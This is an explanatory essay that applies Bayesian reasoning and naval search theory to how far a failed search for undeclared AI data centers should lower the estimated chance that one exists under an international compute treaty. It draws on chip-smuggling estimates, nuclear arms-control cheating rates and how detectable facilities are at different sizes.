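# How much a failed search for hidden AI data centers should lower the probability that one exists

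## What a failed search can show

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would require states to report their large AI data centers, and such an agreement needs a way to check that no state has hidden one. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can search for unreported sites. If they find nothing, either no such site exists or the search missed it. The probability that the search missed a site depends on how likely a hidden site seemed beforehand and how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining the two.

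An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. The chips need a lot of electricity and cooling. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Analysts often measure a data center's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW).

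### What an agreement would limit

No agreement of this kind is in force, and the proposals differ a good deal in how strict they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban the largest training runs, those above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario built around a recommended US–China deal, companies in many countries continue to build more capable systems, but slowly and in full view of one another. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a still weaker agreement, in which the two states declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, with no cap on what the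 resulting models can do.

All three rely on monitoring chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the usual reasons. The most capable models need enormous computing power ("compute"), and the equipment that provides it is bulky enough to detect. Governments can also withhold chips, which are harder to copy than data or algorithms.

### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a verification process that starts with declarations. Organizations with large collections of AI chips report what they own and what they use it for, and a verifier checks that the reports are correct and complete. An undeclared, or hidden, facility is a data center above an agreed size that a state was required to report but did not.

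Baker and colleagues split the verifier's work into four subgoals. Three concern equipment the verifier already knows about: checking that reported training and use happened as described (1A), that the models, data and code involved comply with the rules (1B), and that nobody ran large unreported jobs on declared machines (2A). The fourth (2B) is to verify that no actor has a hidden AI data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that it could use for violations.

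The methods for declared sites do not carry over to 2B. For example, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company keep a database accounting for every hour of chip time. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be a strong result for 2A, but the database would have no entry for a building that the company's government never declared. An auditor could pass every declared site in a country for years without learning much about whether an undeclared one exists. Baker and colleagues do note some overlap, since inspectors who confirm that declared chips have not gone to an undeclared site are also doing part of 2B.

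Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, make much the same distinction, between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. The distinction matters because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a cheating state would pick the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught, so the system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, suspect that the weakest part is the search for hidden capacity. They sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that most attention goes to controlling known sites, while finding unknown sites becomes unworkable soonest as the size of a worrying facility shrinks.

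### Stating the claim

The claim "there are no hidden data centers" needs a size, a territory and a date before anyone can assign it a probability. For example, an analyst could assess the claim that "on June 30, no undeclared facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more was operating on this state's territory."

Size makes the most difference, and published proposals disagree about it by a factor of thousands. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set numbers. The amount of training computation that would be illegal ranges from above 10^24 FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to above 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. People looking for buildings need limits on capacity instead. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about $500,000 worth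 of chips in 2025. Miotti's group and Aguirre set their limits in operations per second. The treaty definition in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an update from the institute that published the Scher draft, equates 16 H100s with 15,840 trillion operations per second. One H100 therefore performs about 10^15, which puts the limits on a common scale:

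| Limit | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Who proposes it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.016 MW | Scher and colleagues: most allowed outside monitored sites |
| 10^17 FLOP per second | about 100 | 0.1 MW | Miotti and colleagues: license required above this |
| 10^18 FLOP per second | about 1,000 | 1 MW | Aguirre: license required above this |
| "Thousands" of high-end chips | thousands | several MW | Baker and colleagues: scale at which their verification applies |
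| 10^19 FLOP per second | about 10,000 | 10 MW | Miotti and colleagues: prohibited above this |
| 10^20 FLOP per second | about 100,000 | 100 MW | Aguirre: prohibited above this |

Sites vary just as widely in what a violator could do with them. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, while 10,000 would take about 56 hours.

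Anyone stating the claim also has to decide whether many small sites count as one. MIRI found that its original definition would let an evader train a model over the internet on thousands of small groups of chips, each below the reporting limit. It has since added a memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, which forces such an evader to use about five times as many sites. Baker and colleagues treat scattered chips as a single cluster if one entity controls them.

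A search of a country's territory would not reveal chips that its government keeps or rents abroad. Daley notes that a real US–China arrangement would depend on cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services. A search also covers only the period in which the searchers gathered their data, and a facility that was an empty shell in June may be running in September. The smallest size of facility that matters may also shrink, since better algorithms let a smaller site do the same work.

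Tracking down nearly all of the world's chips can still leave enough for many hidden data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a plain-language account of the *AI 2040* deal, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. If each were equivalent to roughly one H100, they would fill thirty hidden facilities of 10,000 chips each.

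### The rule for updating

The prior, p, is the probability that a hidden facility exists, as judged before the search result is known. An analyst has to estimate it from evidence such as chip sales and past conduct. The detection probability, d, is the chance that this search would have found the facility if it existed, and it has to be estimated from tests of the search method. The miss probability is 1 − d. A search that finds no undeclared facility produces a negative finding, and the posterior is the probability that a hidden facility exists given that finding.

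In an invented example, the prior probability of a hidden facility (p) is 20%, and the probability that a search would detect one (d) is 80%. Among 1,000 states in this position, 200 have a hidden facility. The searches find 160 of these and miss 40. The other 800 states have nothing to find, so their searches also come back empty. Of the 840 negative findings, 40 are in states with a hidden facility, so the posterior probability is 40/840, or about 4.8%.

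In general, a negative finding arises with probability p(1 − d) from states that have a facility and 1 − p from states that do not. The sum of the two is 1 − pd, so

posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The formula assumes that a search of an innocent state never raises a false alarm. Real searches do raise false alarms, and correcting the formula for them needs separate treatment.

If the prior is still 20% but the search is poor, with d = 10%, the posterior is 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. This failed search barely lowers the probability, whereas the previous one cut it to about a quarter of its starting value.

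The same rule is simpler in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how probable a result is if a hidden facility exists, divided by how probable it is if none does. For a negative finding that is (1 − d)/1, so

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)

With d = 80%, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 20, which is again a probability of 4.8%. With d = 10%, they become 0.9 to 4, or 18%. The table gives other combinations, all illustrative.

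| Detection probability (d) | Posterior if p = 5% | Posterior if p = 20% | Posterior if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

A failed search lowers the probability that a hidden data center exists, as long as the prior probability p is strictly between 0 and 1 and the chance d that the search would have found an existing data center is above zero. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which people often repeat after a negative finding, is therefore false as a general statement. How strong the evidence is depends entirely on d.

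The same conclusion follows from calculating, before the search, how each result would change the probability. In the first example, there is a 16% chance of finding a facility, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 84% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 4.8%. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average 20%, which is the prior. The average always equals the prior, because an analyst who expected the search to move their estimate in one direction should already have moved it. So if finding a facility would raise the analyst's estimate, failing to find one must lower it.

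The saying is right when d is zero or close to it, which can easily happen with hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, mostly by their cooling equipment, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and has no noticeable external cooling. A satellite survey of a whole country that finds nothing could therefore be strong evidence against an unconcealed 10,000-chip site but almost no evidence against the container. The statement "We have no evidence of hidden facilities" is similarly ambiguous, because an official could truthfully make it after a thorough search or after no search at all.

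### Why the answer is never zero

The posterior reaches zero only if d is exactly 100% or the prior was already zero. Nobody working on AI verification proposes a search with a detection probability of 100%. Wasil and colleagues write that no single method is foolproof, though several together can cover one another's gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding its work, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier will never be completely certain and suggest that one might settle for, say, 90%.

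The probability that a hidden data center exists gets steadily harder to reduce as it falls. If it starts at 20%, a single failed search lowers it to 1% only if the search had about a 96% chance of finding an existing data center, and to 0.1% only if that chance was about 99.6%. Each further tenfold reduction requires the searchers to cut their chance of missing one by a factor of about ten.

How much doubt to accept is then a political decision. Daley gives the example of the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. In Daley's account, each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides did not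 agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

### Confidence in the search and confidence in absence

A search with a detection probability d of 80% has a 20% chance of finding nothing if a facility exists. The posterior is the chance that a facility exists given that the search found nothing. It is also 20% only if the prior is about 56%, so a failed search does not generally mean an 80% chance that the state is clean.

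Analysts who agree about the quality of a search can therefore still draw very different conclusions when it finds nothing. With d = 80%, an analyst who initially put the probability of a hidden data center at 20% would lower it to about 5%. One who began at 50% would end at about 17%, and one who began at 90%, perhaps because of a credible defector, would end at about 64%.

An analyst can also be highly confident that a state has no hidden facility after a search that was unlikely to find one. If the prior probability of a hidden facility is 2% and the search had a 10% chance of detecting it, the analyst can correctly report afterwards that the state is 98% likely to have none. The search raised that probability by only about 0.2 percentage points.

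## Setting the starting probability that a hidden facility exists

The updating rule needs a prior probability that a hidden facility exists, which must come from evidence other than the search. An analyst can estimate it from the rate at which states cheated on similar agreements, from an assessment of whether this state would want a hidden facility and could build one, or from a count of the chips that nobody can locate. These methods measure somewhat different things, and each leaves something out.

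### How often states have cheated

The longest record comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews over 50 years of it, covering treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet limits on deployed weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system in each category has had no known major failure. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, and verifiers caught them all.

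Earlier, weaker inspection systems did worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on nuclear sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, including those of Iraq, which nearly built a weapon despite inspections. Inspectors or other states discovered these secret nuclear programs, or the governments running them gave them up, before any produced a bomb.

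That is mostly a record of how well verification worked. Setting a prior requires counting how many states cheated out of how many could have, and the answer depends on the reference class, meaning the set of cases the analyst treats as comparable. The widest class is the roughly 185 states that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board has formally found six of them, or about 3%, in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. But most of the 185 never had much reason to want a bomb, and leaving them out raises the rate a great deal.

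A deal between the United States and China might have more in common with treaties between the superpowers. Baker reports no clear violations of the test bans. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections, and kept running a large secret weapons program for nearly two decades.

| Reference class | Known cheats | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear members of the NPT | 6 of about 185 | 3% |
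| Only members seriously interested in a bomb (the 25 is invented) | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| The two superpowers under the nuclear test bans | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| The two superpowers under the biological weapons ban | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The last two rows contain too few cases to give reliable rates. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k violations in n cases. It assumes that every possible rate was equally plausible beforehand. It raises the estimate for the test bans from zero to 25%, but the estimate for the NPT only from 3.2% to 3.7%.

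Two other corrections are needed, one raising the rate and one lowering it. The known rate leaves out states whose cheating was never discovered, so the true rate is probably higher. For illustration, if three-quarters of cheats are eventually discovered, six known cases imply eight in all. But these rates count states that cheated at any time, and the claim being assessed is about a single date. If a typical cheating state ran a secret program for 10 years out of 50, it was cheating a fifth of the time, and a rate of 3% would fall to 0.6%.

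It is hard to judge how well the nuclear record carries over to AI. Baker sees real similarities, including well-resourced adversaries and nationwide inventories of goods with civilian uses. However, uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and chips are neither. All the strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones, so the early years of an AI agreement might resemble the IAEA's early decades more than its recent record.

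### Motive and capability

An analyst can instead start with the specific state, estimate the probability of each step toward a hidden facility, and multiply them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state's leaders want a hidden facility, a 30% chance that they try to build one if they want it, and a 40% chance that it is running on the date in question if they try. The prior is then 6%. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice each would be a guess.

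How much advantage a secret site gives its owner depends on what the agreement allows. A site with 100,000 chips adds little if declared data centers hold tens of millions, but it might be the most powerful in the world if states have dismantled most of their chips. The advantage also depends on secret knowledge. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* argued that the US and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. The commenter added that if both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

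A good deal of recent evidence indicates that Chinese buyers can obtain chips covertly. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026), a Romanian press account, describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help Chinese companies get advanced chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries.

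This is stronger evidence of capability than of willingness to break a treaty. The smugglers were evading American export controls, which China never agreed to, and selling the chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. A government that tolerates or even assists such smuggling might still keep to a treaty it had signed, particularly one that also bound its rival.

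This approach usefully considers what sets one state apart from the other 184, but anyone can write a persuasive account of why a rival would cheat. An analyst can guard against this by starting from a historical rate and adjusting it for each piece of evidence about the state. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if a hidden facility exists as it is if none does should raise a starting probability of 3% to about 11%.

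### Counting the chips

Chip production is concentrated enough that outsiders can estimate how many chips have been made, subtract those whose owners or locations are known, and examine the rest. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

Many AI chips are currently unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in a general category for China, and 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Tracing a chip to a company also doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers facilities with only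 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI used public sources such as permits and satellite images, and governments exchanging declarations under a treaty could presumably account for many more chips.

Within the remainder, people worry most about smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

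Epoch AI reached this range by estimating the same quantity from both ends of the smuggling route. At the exporting end, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that total, one involving Supermicro servers and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

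The scaling requires a guess at what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount, 300,000 visible chips would mean a total of 375,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected, and 3 million if only 10% is. The median for this half of the model is about 530,000 chips.

At the Chinese end, the model multiplies the number of gray-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (between 204 and 12,000). It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a higher median of about 700,000 chips.

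The two estimates overlap substantially, which is somewhat reassuring. But the combined range begins at 290,000, above the low end of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000), because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which narrows the range even without new evidence. Agreement with earlier work is also weaker support than it seems, because the figures share a source. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI's seller model also draws on that estimate.

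### What missing chips can show

A hidden facility cannot hold more chips than its owner has obtained, so the number of chips unaccounted for limits its size. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for in a country, they could fill at most 66 sites of 10,000 each or six of 100,000 each. If auditors could account for all but 5,000, a hidden site of 10,000 would be impossible.

This limit is only as accurate as the production figures behind it. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, the Chinese technology company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC. An auditor relying on TSMC's customer list would have assigned those dies to the wrong owners. The limit also has to include any chips that a state could remove from its declared sites or make in unmonitored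 factories.

Missing chips are much weaker evidence that a hidden facility exists. A company that bought smuggled chips has a reason to conceal the purchase, but it may run them in an ordinary commercial data center. Other chips may be in storage or spread among small buyers. One seller, quoted in reporting that Epoch AI collected, described orders of 200 or 300 chips.

The Megaspeed case shows how an apparent gap can shrink. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's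 servers, so the matter is not settled. But if Nvidia is right, well over a third of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database never happened.

Some gaps are harder to explain. In the Supermicro case, Grunewald notes, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed over 100 MW of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred MW in total. That is a good reason to doubt that the servers stayed in Thailand, but it does not show where they went or whether anyone gathered them in one place.

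How much a gap in the chip count should raise the probability of a hidden facility depends on how often that many chips would be missing anyway. Suppose that a gap of several hundred thousand chips would appear in 90% of cases where a state has a hidden facility and in 80% of cases where it has none. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which would raise a prior of 20% only to 22%. These numbers are invented, but the true ratio is probably not far above one as long as smuggling for commercial reasons is common. It would be higher under a mature agreement that had accounted for nearly every chip, because a large gap would then be unusual.

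### What a government could divert before a deal

Companies dodging export controls are an imperfect guide to what a government could do if it were preparing to cheat on a treaty. The AI Futures Project modeled the government case in a supplement to *AI 2040* on covert AI projects. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the scenario's recommended policies. It estimates that when the deal starts, China could have 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

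The upper end of the interval is close to the 1.5% of chips that the two governments would fail to find in Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million before the model allows for later detection. Even the low end is 20 times the size of a 10,000-chip facility.

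Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, calls the analysis behind these figures a current best guess and reports that many people on the team had different intuitions while writing it. The assumptions about competence probably matter most, since a clumsy diversion might leave clear evidence and careless American enforcement might allow far more diversion.

The estimate also assumes that China decides to cheat. It does not include the probability of that decision, so "0.1% to 1.4%" is not the chance that a hidden project exists. The estimate is most useful for indicating how large a hidden project might be if there is one.

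### Spreading the prior over sizes

Small hidden facilities are easier to supply and harder to find than large ones, so it is better to divide the prior among ranges of size than to use a single prior for all facilities. In the invented example below, the prior totals 20%, and a search is much better at finding large facilities than small ones.

| Size of largest hidden facility (H100-equivalents) | Prior | Detection probability | Posterior |
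|---|---|---|---|
| None above 100 | 80% | – | 86.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 6% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4% | 80% | 0.9% |
| Over 100,000 | 2% | 99% | 0.02% |

The last column is each prior multiplied by the probability that the search finds nothing in that case, divided by the sum of these products, 92.6%. The overall probability of a hidden facility falls only from 20% to 13.6%. But the probability of one with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents falls from 6% to 0.9%, and the probability that the largest hidden facility has between 100 and 1,000 rises slightly.

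If chip accounting shows that only 50,000 chips are missing, the analyst has to set the bottom row to zero before the search starts and divide its 2% among the other rows.

### How an agreement changes the prior

A prior formed before an agreement will usually be wrong afterwards, because the agreement changes what states want to do and which states must declare anything.

One reason is deterrence. Baker argues that when verification is weak, states have less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat before a rival does. In the simplest model, inspectors detect a hidden facility with probability d, and the state gains G if the facility goes undetected and loses L if they find it. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − d)G is greater than dL. If the loss is four times the gain, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter. A good search therefore reduces the probability of a hidden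 facility in two ways, by discouraging the state from building one and by making a negative finding more informative. However, the deterrent effect depends on what the state believes about d, and the state may know about weaknesses that the inspectors have missed.

States that intend to cheat may also be less likely to join an agreement. Baker notes that three states that developed nuclear weapons never joined the NPT and a fourth left it. Suppose that 10 of 100 states intend to cheat, and that 90% of the honest states join but only 30% of the others do. The members are then 81 honest states and 3 cheats, so the prior that a member intends to cheat is 3.6% instead of 10%. This selection effect would lower the prior less for a US–China deal, which cannot exist unless both countries sign. A state might also join because it wants its rival to slow down while it does not.

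Negotiations can raise the starting probability by giving states time to prepare. When American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP. A treaty that took years to negotiate would give much more warning.

### The objection that priors are arbitrary

Any conclusion about whether a facility exists implies a prior. For example, an official who says that a search with d = 80% has settled the matter is assuming that the prior was low. This is a problem for the objection that inspectors should report only what they found, without priors, because a method that yields 0.6% with one reference class and 50% with another is not worth much.

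Choosing 50% to represent ignorance does not avoid the problem, because it can imply near certainty about a related question. If each of ten states independently had a 50% chance of having a hidden facility, the chance that at least one of them had one would be 99.9%.

A more reasonable response is to use a range. Suppose the evidence supports any prior from 3% to 30%. After a failed search with d = 80%, the range is 0.6% to 7.9%, and after one with d = 95%, it is 0.2% to 2.1%. If a government accepts a 5% risk, only the search with d = 95% brings the whole range below that threshold. Analysts at opposite ends of the range never fully agree, though, because their odds still differ by a factor of about 14 however many searches fail.

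Governments are likely to disagree in just this way, since each knows its own intentions and has to guess at the other's. It can then be useful to work backwards and ask what prior a sceptic would need in order to remain worried. Dividing the odds of the remaining doubt by 1 − d gives the answer:

| Detection probability (d) | Prior needed to remain at 5% | Prior needed to remain at 10% |
|---|---|---|
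| 50% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 80% | 21% | 36% |
| 95% | 51% | 69% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% |

Someone who still sees a 10% chance of a hidden facility after a failed search with d = 95% must have started at 69%. To get there from the 3% rate among NPT members, they would need evidence about 70 times as likely if a facility exists as if none does. They may have such evidence, and colleagues can ask to see it. The analyst also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If they used chip records to set the prior, an audit of the same records cannot also count as part of the search.

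A sceptic with no such evidence may have an ordinary prior but doubt that the search would have found a facility, in which case the disagreement is about d.

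## Measuring how likely a search is to find a facility

Every example so far has used an invented number for the detection probability d. A real estimate comes from a detection function, a formula or curve that gives the chance of detection for a given search effort, distance or facility size. Mathematicians worked out the first detection functions during the Second World War to help the US Navy hunt German submarines. These functions show why a search can cover a whole area and still miss what is in it. Because data centers differ from ships, analysts also need to test their search methods on buildings.

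### Search theory

The mathematician Bernard Koopman did much of the early work on search theory in a research group that reported to the head of the US Navy. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), the group had established many of the field's basic concepts by the spring of 1942.

A lookout on a patrol aircraft is more likely to spot a vessel near the aircraft's path than one far off to the side. The lateral range curve, p(x), gives the probability of detecting an object that the aircraft passes at a sideways distance x. The area under the curve is the sweep width, W:

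W = ∫ p(x) dx

For example, a sensor that detects everything within 1 kilometer on each side, and nothing farther away, has a sweep width of 2 kilometers. A sensor that detects half of the objects within 2 kilometers on each side, and none farther away, has the same sweep width. Both would find the same number of objects on average over a large area where the objects are evenly scattered.

Sweep width depends on the object and the conditions as well as the sensor. *The Theory of Search* (1996), a U.S. Coast Guard guide for rescue planners, lists the observer's fatigue, the object's color and the weather among the many factors that affect it. A sweep width measured with large ships on a clear day therefore does not apply to a search for a life raft in fog.

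Suppose an aircraft flies a random path of length L over an area A that contains one stationary object. Divide the path into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so its chance of passing over the object is WL/(nA). The chance that all n pieces miss is (1 − WL/(nA))^n, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows. The probability of detection is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−WL/A)

This is the random-search formula. The ratio WL/A, called the coverage, is the area the sensor sweeps divided by the area to be searched. If the sweep width is 2 kilometers and the area is 10,000 square kilometers, a path of 5,000 kilometers gives a coverage of 1. The aircraft finds the object 63% of the time, because a random path crosses some places more than once and misses others. Doubling the path raises the probability to 86%. Parallel tracks exactly 2 kilometers apart, flown with a sensor that detects everything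 in range, would reach 100% in 5,000 kilometers.

| Coverage | Random search | Coast Guard planning curve | Perfect sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The middle column combines a model of a lookout spotting a warship's wake from the air with perfectly parallel search tracks. According to the U.S. Coast Guard guide, rescue planners had relied on this model for about 50 years without anyone confirming it for any situation. It generally overstates the chance of detection for small objects and in poor conditions. The random-search formula may be more accurate when navigation errors, changes in the weather and other surprises disrupt the plan.

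Even the random-search formula can overestimate the chance of finding an object if the searchers make a systematic error. In the guide's example, crews fly a pattern designed for a stationary object when the object is actually drifting, so they cover a very different area from the one they intended.

An official who reports that satellites have photographed an entire country has therefore stated the coverage, which does not determine d. With a coverage of 1, d could be 63% or 100%, or much less if the sweep width came from tests on easier targets.

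Uncertainty about the sensor also tends to lower d. Suppose a planner expects a coverage of 4, for which the random-search formula gives a 1.8% chance of a miss. If the true sweep width is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what the planner assumed, the coverage is either 2 or 6, and the average chance of a miss is 6.9%. Richardson describes detection functions he helped develop for sensors of uncertain capability.

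### From ships to buildings

A satellite can photograph every building in a country, so distance matters much less than it does at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes between detecting an object and recognizing it as the one the searchers want. Its example is the International Ice Patrol, whose radar picks up both ships and icebergs, so operators calculate each object's course and speed to tell which it is. A search for a hidden data center can likewise fail when a satellite image clearly shows the roof but nobody recognizes what is under it.

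A useful detection function for buildings therefore gives the probability of recognizing a facility of each size. Size matters because it changes a data center's signature, the features that distinguish it from neighboring buildings.

Recognizing a facility in an image is only one of the steps that must succeed for a search to find it. As an illustration, if there is a 90% chance that the survey includes a recent, cloud-free image of the site, an 80% chance that analysts mark it as suspicious, and a 90% chance that a follow-up inspection confirms what it is, then d is about 65%. A test of the analysts alone would give 80%.

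Visits to suspect buildings work in a similar way. If inspectors made 1,000 visits to 1,000 buildings at random, without noting where they had been, they would never enter about 37% of them. Working through a list of the buildings avoids repeat visits. But if there is only an 80% chance that the hidden facility is on the list, d cannot exceed 80%, however careful the inspectors are.

### How detection changes with size

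Koopmanschap and Barten compare the main search methods for facilities of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They judge whether each method works at each size but do not estimate probabilities. They mainly analyze how unusual a data center would look.

| H100-equivalents | What images of the outside show | What electricity records show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Cooling equipment on a very large scale | About 100 MW, though some cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW |
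| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers at a building of about 2,000 square meters | About 10 MW, comparable to some factories and university campuses |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | About 1 MW, comparable to a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 0.1 MW, comparable to millions of US businesses |

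The clearest change is between facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents and those with 1,000. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and small buildings seldom have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. At 100 H100-equivalents, the remaining equipment is a kind found on 43% of all US commercial buildings.

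Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, which helps somewhat with smaller sites, but they still photograph only the outside. Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a building that looks ordinary may draw far too much power, day and night. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and many factories also run around the clock. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but the load wouldn't show that the customer was running AI chips.

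Informants, building permits, sales records and company documents are also less useful for finding smaller facilities, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so the suppliers of those components may have useful records.

All of this describes facilities that nobody is trying to hide. A state hiding one could refuse to allow foreign aircraft overhead or to hand over electricity records, which would not show a site that generated its own power anyway. Searchers could still use satellites and human sources without its permission, but concealment could make both less effective. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten will not rule out even large hidden facilities. They say active concealment is under-investigated and the uncertainty about it is large.

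Other sensors may help, but how much is unclear. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using infrared satellites, because a working data center may stay in a narrow temperature range all day. It also proposes geophysical sensors, which can pick up signs of underground construction, to make secret underground sites less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about searching with such sensors, because they have to be near the suspected facility. That makes them better for confirming a suspicion than for surveying a country.

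### Tests on real data centers

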